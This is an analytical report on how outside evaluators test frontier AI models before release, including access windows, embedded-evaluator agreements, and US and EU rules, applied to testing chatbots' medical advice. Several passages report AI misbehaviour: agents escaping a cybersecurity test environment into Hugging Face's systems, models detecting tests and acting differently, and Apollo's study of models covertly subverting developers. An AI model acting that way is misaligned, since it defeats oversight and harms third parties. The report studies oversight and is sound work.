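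### How long outside evaluators get

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the published access times from system cards and evaluators' reports, using Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and checking some of the entries. The table lists those with a reasonably definite length.

| Model and release | Outside evaluator | Documented time |
|---|---|---|
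| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 12 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week for most of the work |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or 3 weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than 1 week |
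| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week, with at least 2 to 3 days of red teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Seven of the 13 periods lasted a week or less. None of the documented work lasted the 20 business days that European guidance describes as appropriate for most systemic risks, though METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint four weeks before release. The periods are not strictly comparable because some measure access and others measure work. Many companies and evaluators publish no times, so nobody can tell whether these periods are typical.

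The shortest entry is for Claude Opus 4.6, which Apollo declined to formally assess. Apollo received one checkpoint on January 24, 2026, and another on January 26, and Anthropic released the model on February 5. Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest. miclchen found in Anthropic's system card that Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected to need significant time to develop the necessary experiments.

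Apollo's decision was probably the most honest choice available, and Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing it. But the decision was neither a pass nor a warning, and a reader who skims a system card and sees a respected evaluator's name could easily take it as approval. Anthropic could also launch the model without Apollo's assessment, because their agreement evidently did not make one a condition of release.

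### What a short window and an unfinished checkpoint prevent

A week can be enough to run an existing test, but it is rarely enough to find out why the results look strange. For example, a hospital team might get access to a new chatbot for eight days. On the first day, it checks that the accounts work and that the settings match the planned product. On the second, it sends 1,000 prepared cases, and physicians grade the answers over the next three days. On the sixth day, the team notices that the chatbot gives worse advice to patients who write in short, misspelled sentences. To learn whether the spelling, the length or the missing details cause the problem, the team has to write several hundred new cases and have physicians agree on the right answers. The access ends before these are ready, so the company learns that a fault exists but not what to change.

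Any fix the company makes in response to the evaluators' findings needs to be tested. If the evaluators lose access on the day they report, the company has to do that testing itself.

Results from an unfinished checkpoint may also not apply to the version that users get. METR, for example, spent its seven days with GPT-4.5 testing an earlier checkpoint. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it gave o3's outside testers both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. This arrangement is better because evaluators can develop their tests on the early version and get their results from the final one.

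Repeating the test need not take long. About 800 cases are enough to detect a change of two percentage points in accuracy between the checkpoint and the final version, if exactly one of the two is correct on 4% of the cases, according to the formula for paired tests in the account of GPT-4. A panel of physicians recruited in advance could grade that many new answers in the last few days before launch.

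### Why evaluators moved inside the companies

For severe risks, even a long testing period before release may start too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. A company may use a powerful model internally long before release, and the model could do damage there. Many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested.

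An incident in July 2026 strengthened the first reason. During a cybersecurity exercise, a group of OpenAI's agents left their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Testing the final model before release could not have prevented this, because it happened during development.

By then METR had already tried closer access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several companies let METR study their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and gave it private information about how staff used and supervised the models. METR wrote each company a private report, then wrote a public one after the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose.

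After the Hugging Face incident, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated inside OpenAI. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. Even with full access, three people can read very little of that material in six days, and physicians given a million health conversations would face the same problem.

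In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI followed on September 12 and promised evaluators "employee-like access". The heads of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also spoke in favour of embedding outside evaluators.

### What the September letter asked for

Six days after Altman's pledge, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations published an open letter on what embedding should involve. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) contains five conditions:

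1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. They also meet the limits on ownership, other business and payment described at the start.
2. Each company takes in several organisations with different expertise, and they may tell the public where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators explain their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. The company may remove material from a report only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and only within a time limit.
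4. Companies do not retaliate over unflattering findings. Evaluators have reasonable protection against lawsuits, and funding that will not disappear after bad news.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including systems, data, tools and offices, and can talk to relevant staff alone. Companies may still protect sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

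The signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. They also included the chief executive of Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff, whose organisations reached agreements with OpenAI two months later. Evaluators know best what they need, but they also benefit from generous terms, so the letter is partly their opening position in a negotiation.

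Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, conflicted with the letter, whose first condition rules out evaluators that have other significant business with the company. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic acknowledged that standards for access, reporting and funding were not yet settled, and said it was discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own money.

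### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, which it calls "embedded assessors". It linked the agreements to a voluntary accord that AI companies had signed at the White House. The table summarises the accounts in Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

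| Evaluator | What it will study | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Paid |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Paid |
| METR | Unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and OpenAI's ability to detect such behaviour | Unpaid, but may accept computing or API credits |
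| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests of a model's alignment after training are adequate | Unpaid, but may accept computing or API credits |

Transluce also plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses such test results to decide whether a model is ready for release. This is the planned work most relevant to everyday errors. OpenAI released the faulty GPT-4o update because its managers gave too little weight to expert testers' doubts, and an outsider studying release decisions could notice this kind of problem without grading the model's answers.

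#### Scope

Each evaluator examines a question it has agreed with OpenAI. Apollo will check four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that people could detect the reasoning behind it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, under which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. That is 24 person-months of work, far more than any evaluator could do in the windows listed above.

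Apollo can see relevant code, training data and records, and can prompt intermediate checkpoints, but only for agreed models and periods. METR may set its own priorities within one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than METR proposed in October. METR wrote then that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

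Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objected that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say on so much of what outsiders examine. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied that the company is giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing its main safety claims. These descriptions can both be accurate, because a narrow scope lets a small team go deep, but the company can also use it to keep the team away from awkward subjects. Readers can tell why the scope is narrow only if the evaluators publish what they asked for and did not get.

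#### Staff

Apollo may talk to employees whom OpenAI has selected and authorised, and it can suggest others. Its evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any other employee who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI answered that evaluators can ask to speak to people not yet on the authorised list and can obtain official statements about things they have learned informally.

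A dispute in the autumn made the list more important. OpenAI dismissed three employees, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe it was because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account and says the three broke its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Whoever is right, employees who watched the dispute may be careful about what they tell an evaluator, even one on the approved list. The letter's fourth condition protects evaluators from retaliation but doesn't mention the employees who talk to them.

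#### Payment and conflicts of interest

The letter allows evaluators to be paid as long as the payment does not depend on their findings, so Apollo and Goodfire can accept money. But even when the fee is fixed, an evaluator who hopes for a second contract has a reason to be lenient. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem "as always, is money", because nobody has yet found a business model for such work. METR and Transluce take no fee but still need OpenAI's permission to continue.

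Goodfire has the closest ties to OpenAI. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve the models, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The rejected offer suggests that Goodfire wants to remain separate, though it doesn't show that Goodfire is free to criticise OpenAI. The work may be valuable, but Goodfire's role seems closer to a consultant's than an auditor's.

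#### Redaction and publication

Apollo will publish two reports, each giving its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. If information is removed, Apollo can explain how that affects what readers can check.

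OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo itself for security, to protect intellectual property, or because sharing it is technically infeasible. It has agreed not to withhold data merely because it would look bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

Apollo Research has argued that an evaluator can make a company's claims more credible by examining secret material and publishing only the conclusion. The public must then trust the evaluator, since nobody else can repeat the analysis. This may be unavoidable for training records, but when a model gives a wrong answer, evaluators can publish the question, the answer and the physicians' reasoning without revealing how the model works.

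#### Disputes

Apollo cannot publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, or if material is redacted, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo's main recourse in a disagreement is therefore to tell readers about it.

The evaluators can also talk directly to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees this work for the board of the OpenAI Foundation and will see the full reports. This partly meets the letter's third condition. If managers remove a worrying passage, the committee can still read it, though the public cannot.

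Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, because no one forced OpenAI to create it, but concludes that it does not fulfil Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The open letter had proposed minimum conditions two months earlier, so OpenAI had a proposal to work from, though not an established standard. It seems reasonable to judge the programme by its second round, and to count the first as a start if the list of approved employees has grown by then and the reports have included bad news. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives another test, which is whether the findings influence the company's decisions.

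### Which terms a university or hospital could use

A team that tests for errors and bias could adopt most of the rules on publication and money unchanged. It would also need to examine its other dealings with the company. A hospital that buys the company's software, or hopes for an early copy of its next product, has the same kind of conflict of interest as Accenture.

Apollo's practice of testing specific claims would suit medicine well. A company might claim, for example, that its chatbot recommends emergency care in at least 95% of emergencies. If outside physicians sent it 100 different emergencies and it got only 90 right, the claim would be doubtful, because a chatbot that met the 95% mark would get 90 or fewer right only about 3% of the time. The team must also be free to test for problems outside the company's claims, such as a bias the company has never looked for.

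The team wouldn't need much of the access that embedded evaluators contest, such as source code, training records and the company's internal messages. A few conversations with product staff would help, mainly to learn which facts about a user reach the model. The company could use OpenAI's procedure for confirming employees' statements to certify in writing that the tested version has the same instructions, filters and memory as the one it plans to launch.

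*Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on 28 earlier works about AI evaluation, proposes that every evaluation disclose who the evaluators are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. A hospital could fit these disclosures on one page, and a reader would know whether "tested by physicians" meant three days with a checkpoint or two months with the final product.

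### What such a team would need that the embedded evaluators do not

The most important addition is realistic conversations. In a paper published on November 13, 2026, Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

Realism also matters because results from one setting may not hold in another. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, cites a randomised trial by METR in which programmers took longer to finish tasks with AI tools, although people had expected them to work faster. A chatbot that can identify the right treatment may likewise fail to get a worried parent to act on it.

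OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about what a test was designed to detect were more likely to respect warnings in real use than in comparable test cases. Even so, models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. These tests measured whether models obeyed restrictions, and the pattern may differ for medical advice. If it is the same, a hospital can trust its comparison of a new model with the old one more than its estimate of how often either model errs.

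The rules for embedded evaluators may keep outsiders from seeing the company's records of real conversations. The letter's fifth condition lets companies protect customers' sensitive data, and what people tell a chatbot about their health is highly sensitive. This exception could deny a team testing medical advice the best evidence, though a team testing for deception can mostly work around it.

A hospital team could get the evidence in several ways while respecting users' privacy. Patients could agree to donate their conversations. The company could remove identifying details and let the team's physicians read a sample on its premises, which may be the best reason for the team to embed there. Or the company's staff could run the team's analysis and return only the results, as Meta's staff did in the 2020 election studies, though the physicians would have to trust that the staff had left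 out nothing important.

Choosing the sample is difficult. Suppose one health conversation in 200 concerns an emergency. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about five, and the team would need about 20,000 conversations to find 100. It would have to use software to pick out likely emergencies first. But such software may look for words like "ambulance" and miss patients who do not realise how ill they are, for whom the chatbot's advice matters most. Physicians should also read a random sample of the conversations that the software rejected.

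To test for bias, the team would still have to edit the real conversations, for example by changing a patient's sex or race, and compare the advice, as in the paired tests of GPT-4. This is difficult in a long conversation because the chatbot may ask the second patient a different question, and the original reply will no longer fit. Someone would have to write down the facts of each case so that an actor or another model could answer any question the chatbot asks without changing the patient's condition.

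Finally, the team would have to keep its cases secret from the company whose computers process them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators need privacy too, because a test loses its value if the developer can prepare for it. The contract could forbid the company to store the messages or train on them, but an outsider would struggle to verify compliance. A team with 1,000 cases could instead send 500 to the first checkpoint and keep 500 for the final version. If the model did much better on the old cases than on equally difficult new ones, the team would have reason to suspect that the company had fixed those particular answers without correcting the underlying fault.

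## What laws and voluntary commitments require

OpenAI's embedded assessors work under agreements that the company chose to sign, and a hospital team would need a similar agreement. A law could instead require companies to allow outside testing. But the rules for frontier models in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois mainly concern catastrophes, and none requires an outside test of a chatbot's everyday answers before release. The rules that cover ordinary harm apply to narrower products, such as medical devices, chatbots for children and hiring tools.

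| Rule | Who tests, and when | Harms covered | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The company and, with two exceptions, independent evaluators, before release | Systemic risks | The company holds the model back until it judges the risk acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | The company, which reports by the time of release | Catastrophic risks | The company publishes a summary and may still release |
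| New York's RAISE Act | The company, under its own published framework | Catastrophic risks | No outside verdict on release |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The company, plus independent auditors every year from 2028 | Catastrophic risks | The audit follows the calendar, not releases |
| US medical-device law | The maker, with government review before sale for many devices | Risks of the intended medical use | The government can keep the device off the market |
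| California's SB 1119 | The company, before release, plus independent audits | Harm to children | The company documents how it will reduce the risk |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | An independent auditor, within the year before use | Unequal selection by sex and race | The employer publishes the result and may still use the tool |
| White House accord (voluntary) | An outside auditor or evaluator, with no date set | Mainly severe risks | A board committee oversees repairs |

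### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Companies can meet them in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act by requesting information, demanding access to models or ordering recalls.

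The full text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A company that signs must assess a model before putting it on the market, and both its own staff and external evaluators must test it. The external evaluators must be independent of the company in their finances, operations and management, and free from its control when they reach their conclusions.

One of the two exceptions applies if the new model is at least as safe as a model that has already been through the process or was on sale before the Code came out. The new model must score at most slightly higher on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, and the company must know of no other change that would materially raise the risk. The faulty GPT-4o update might have qualified, because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and so did not know how much the model's behaviour had changed.

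The other exception applies if the company searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, but it may still release the model.

The Code requires that evaluators have enough time to design, run and analyse their tests, and gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what is appropriate for most systemic risks. Because this is an example and not a fixed minimum, a company can argue that a familiar test needs less time. Actual periods can be far shorter. NPR reported that SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days, but received four and had to narrow its assessment. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice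 before a release.

#### Whether errors and bias count

Every company that signs the Code must examine four risks: loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code's examples include risks to public mental health and to non-discrimination. But a risk is systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The Code lists hallucination and discriminatory bias as possible sources of systemic risk, and does not always require a separate test for them.

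Bad advice about asthma, for example, could reach people across Europe. But weaker models also give bad advice, probably more often, so a company could argue that the danger is not specific to advanced capabilities. It could still choose to include medical errors in its assessment, and the reason to do so grows stronger as more people rely on chatbots for health advice.

The Code clearly applies to everyday errors once they have seriously harmed someone. The company must report a death to the EU's AI Office within 10 days of learning that its model was involved, and serious harm to someone's health within 15 days. It may therefore have to report a death caused by bad medical advice even though the Code did not clearly require the test that could have prevented it.

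#### What follows from a bad result

If the company finds a systemic risk unacceptable, it must withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess it again. This is the strongest consequence in any of the frontier-model rules covered here. However, the company writes the criteria and makes the decision, so an outside evaluator's finding can inform the decision but does not determine it. The company must tell the AI Office whether and how outside results influenced its decision, and provide any available reports from the evaluators.

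The Code also helps researchers after a model's release. Companies must give enough independent evaluators free access to their models, must not train on the test questions without permission, and must not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. Companies normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. These terms apply only to research on systemic risks, although a hospital team would want all of them too.

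Industry representatives opposed mandatory outside assessment while experts were drafting the Code. The European think tank interface called this requirement arguably the most contentious measure in the drafting process. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* defends the final rule as an answer to longstanding concerns about companies.

### The three state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to companies that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. Under the signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), such a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. By the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside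 evaluators took part. A company that used no outside evaluators can report that and still release the model.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells 60 people with worsening asthma to wait until the next day to seek care, and all of them die. This would fall outside the definition, because the deaths happened in separate incidents and bad advice is not one of the three listed kinds of conduct.

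The company must also publish each model's intended uses and the languages it supports, but not how accurate it is in each language. One of OpenAI's testers found that GPT-4 invented more facts in Farsi than in English, and a company could list Farsi as supported without disclosing such a gap. The ban on misleading statements covers statements about catastrophic risk and the company's own framework, but not about the quality of health advice.

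Under one provision, giving a model to someone mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a company can let a hospital test an unreleased model without first publishing the report.

Earlier versions of SB 53 were stricter. Amendments described by the California State Assembly would have required outside auditors to check each year, starting in 2030, whether companies followed their own safety protocols, but the signed law does not. Lawmakers also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. The publicity would probably hurt a company with billions in revenue more than the fine would.

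New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that ban. The law does not require outside testing before release and, like California's, is aimed at catastrophes.

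Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. An annual audit can show whether a company follows its safety procedures, but it is poorly timed for catching a fault in a particular model, because a company that releases a model every ten weeks would release about five between audits. As a frontier-safety law, SB 315 also does not require that clinicians check a model's answers to ordinary medical questions.

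#### Rules for the auditors

From January 2029, a California law, AB 1405, will require anyone who audits an AI company's internal controls for compliance with state law to register. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), auditors may not have interests likely to impair their objectivity, review their own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the company within the past 12 months. A companion law, SB 813, creates a voluntary state credential for verification organisations.

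Neither law requires an AI company to hire an auditor, though an audit can help reduce the company's legal liability. Both laws concern internal controls, so a hospital that tests a chatbot's answers would probably not need to register. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up the implementation of both laws and raised the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier companies.

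Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argued that industry cannot "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own audit regime while national and international standards were still being developed. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that OpenAI supported both laws.

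### When a chatbot is a medical device

American law offers a more direct way to test a model's medical answers before release, but it depends on what the maker says the product is for. Broadly, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent disease. Makers of many devices that carry more than minimal risk must submit evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling them, and the agency can refuse permission.

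The same model can fall under different rules depending partly on how a company advertises it. A company that says its chatbot can tell users whether their chest pain is a heart attack is describing a medical device. The company has a good argument that the chatbot is not a device if it advertises it only as a way to prepare questions for a doctor. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. That statement is important evidence but is not conclusive, because the FDA can also consider how a product is designed and sold. For example, a chatbot that tells a particular patient to see a doctor within 48 hours appears to be doing something much like triage, even if the company describes it differently.

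Software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle, with no connection to diagnosing or treating disease, is not a medical device. Some software that supports health professionals is also excluded, provided they can check the basis of its recommendations themselves, but this exclusion does not cover software that advises patients. The FDA revised its guidance on wellness products and on software for clinical decisions on January 6, 2026, the day before OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health. The revisions generally gave companies more freedom but kept the distinction between professionals and patients. Neither document sets a test that a general chatbot must pass before release.

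The FDA has looked more closely at mental health. In November 2025, its advisory committee discussed mental health devices that use generative AI. Tobey and colleagues report that the agency had approved none by February 2026, although it had given at least two a designation that speeds up review. They suspect that some companies avoid the process by describing their chatbots as wellness products. This gives companies an incentive to make vague claims, since openly claiming that a chatbot can treat depression subjects it to a review it might otherwise avoid.

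Even a full review might not show whether a tool improves patients' health, which is what they care about most. A 2025 report in the Journal of the American Medical Association, quoted by Tobey and colleagues, notes that FDA clearance does not necessarily require proof of better clinical outcomes. The report also says that generative tools can do so many tasks that they strain a system built around a stated use. A maker can test a device that reads heart scans on heart scans, but a general chatbot may have to answer questions about any disease, in any words the patient chooses.

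### The vetoed bill on children's chatbots

In October 2025 Newsom vetoed a California bill, AB 1064, that came close to requiring a safety test before release. It would have let companies offer companion chatbots to children only if the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct, such as encouraging self-harm or having sexual conversations. Tobey and colleagues point out that a company would probably have had to evaluate its chatbot in advance to meet that standard. A company without good evidence would have been taking a legal risk, so the bill did not need to name an evaluator.

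Bauer-Kahan, who also wrote this bill, has compared chatbots with cribs and car seats. In Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026), she said that society designs those products to be safe but gives children technology without expecting it to be safe too. Supporters could also point to Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot gave him information about methods.

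Newsom said he shared the bill's goal, but he wrote in his veto message that its restrictions were so broad they might unintentionally ban minors from using these products altogether. He also wrote that young people need to learn to use AI safely. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) notes that he has rejected other online safety bills he considered too restrictive or premature.

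His objection has a statistical basis. By the rule of three, a company that tests 3,000 varied conversations and finds no harmful answer can be fairly confident only that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. That could still mean up to 1,000 harmful answers in a million conversations with children. No sample can show that a model is incapable of a harmful answer. A court might have read "foreseeably" more leniently, but a cautious company might have blocked children from using its model while it waited for a ruling. A law could avoid this problem by setting a maximum rate and specifying how many conversations of which kinds a company must test.

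In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026), a company must assess the risks of a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, and document measures that reasonably reduce them, before offering it to children in California. The company also needs a protocol for conversations about suicide, including referrals to crisis services. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026) describes the law as the first in the country to require independent child safety audits of such companies.

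The law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. A general chatbot could fit this definition because it depends on what the system can do. OpenAI publicly supported the law. The required assessment should catch a crisis message as unreliable as the one Mount Sinai found in ChatGPT Health, at least for children, but the law is much less likely to cover a wrong answer about a rash.

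### Local Law 144: a required bias audit

New York City has required independent tests for bias since July 2023, but only for software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Under Local Law 144, an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor may not have helped develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

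#### The impact ratio

The auditor first calculates a selection rate for each group, which is the number of people the tool selects divided by the number who applied. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / highest selection rate.

Suppose 1,000 men and 800 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 400 men and 240 women for interviews. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 30 / 40 = 0.75. If the tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Auditors repeat the calculation for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. They may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which keeps unreliable figures out of the report but can hide how the tool treats small groups.

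Federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool scores 0.4 can publish the figure and keep using the tool, although rejected candidates might cite the figure in a lawsuit under other laws.

The ratio also does not show whether a difference is justified. It could be 0.75 because more men than women had the required licence, or because the tool penalised women for career breaks that have nothing to do with the job. A paired test, which changes only the applicant's sex, would separate these explanations.

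For medical advice, the ratio between two groups' rates of correct answers could be misleading. If a chatbot sends 90% of White patients with emergencies to hospital and 81% of equally ill Black patients, the ratio is 0.9, which is above the federal warning level. But the chatbot misses 10% of the White patients and 19% of the Black patients, almost twice the rate. A medical version of the law would need to compare error rates.

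#### What happened in practice

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. This does not prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human decisions, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that the law does not apply, or is ignoring it.

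New York City did little to check whether companies complied with its law on automated hiring tools. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), New York State's comptroller reported that the responsible city department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Relying on complaints was unlikely to work because rejected candidates cannot see how the software scored anyone else.

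The fines are also small, at up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, although they can accumulate daily. For a large employer, publishing a bad ratio may cost more than paying the fine. The law still shows that a government can define a bias measure precisely enough for auditors to calculate it. Such a rule would be easier to enforce against frontier AI developers, because there are only a few of them and their model releases are public.

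### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under its four layers of control, companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, engage an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess it, and have an independent board committee oversee the results and any repairs.

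The accord's general aim is that technology should behave "as intended", which could include giving safe medical advice. But the specific risks it names are cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that break into other systems. The outside evaluator checks whether the company's controls work, not whether the model's answers are right. A company could therefore satisfy the accord without the evaluator testing its chatbot on medical questions.

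The accord has no legal force or penalties, names no agency to supervise it, and does not specify what an auditor must test, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding". If a company falsely told customers that it had kept to the accord, authorities might be able to treat the claim as deceptive advertising under consumer law. They can also sue over the results of poor safety practices. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control, ITPro reported.

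The accord has still had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when announcing its four embedded assessors. It also marked a change of attitude in the White House. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience", according to Eastland in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. The accord leaves open the possibility that its steps will later become law.

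### Should release depend on an outside result?

The main argument for legally requiring outside evaluations is that it would give evaluators more bargaining power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies can almost dictate terms to evaluators. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be. When SecureBio's testing time shrank, it could only narrow its work, because OpenAI did not need its result to launch. If OpenAI had needed the result, it would have had a reason to provide accounts promptly, answer questions and leave enough time. A requirement would also apply to competitors, so a careful company would not lose customers by waiting. Where weak liability leaves users to bear most of the harm, a required test would make the company address some of it before release.

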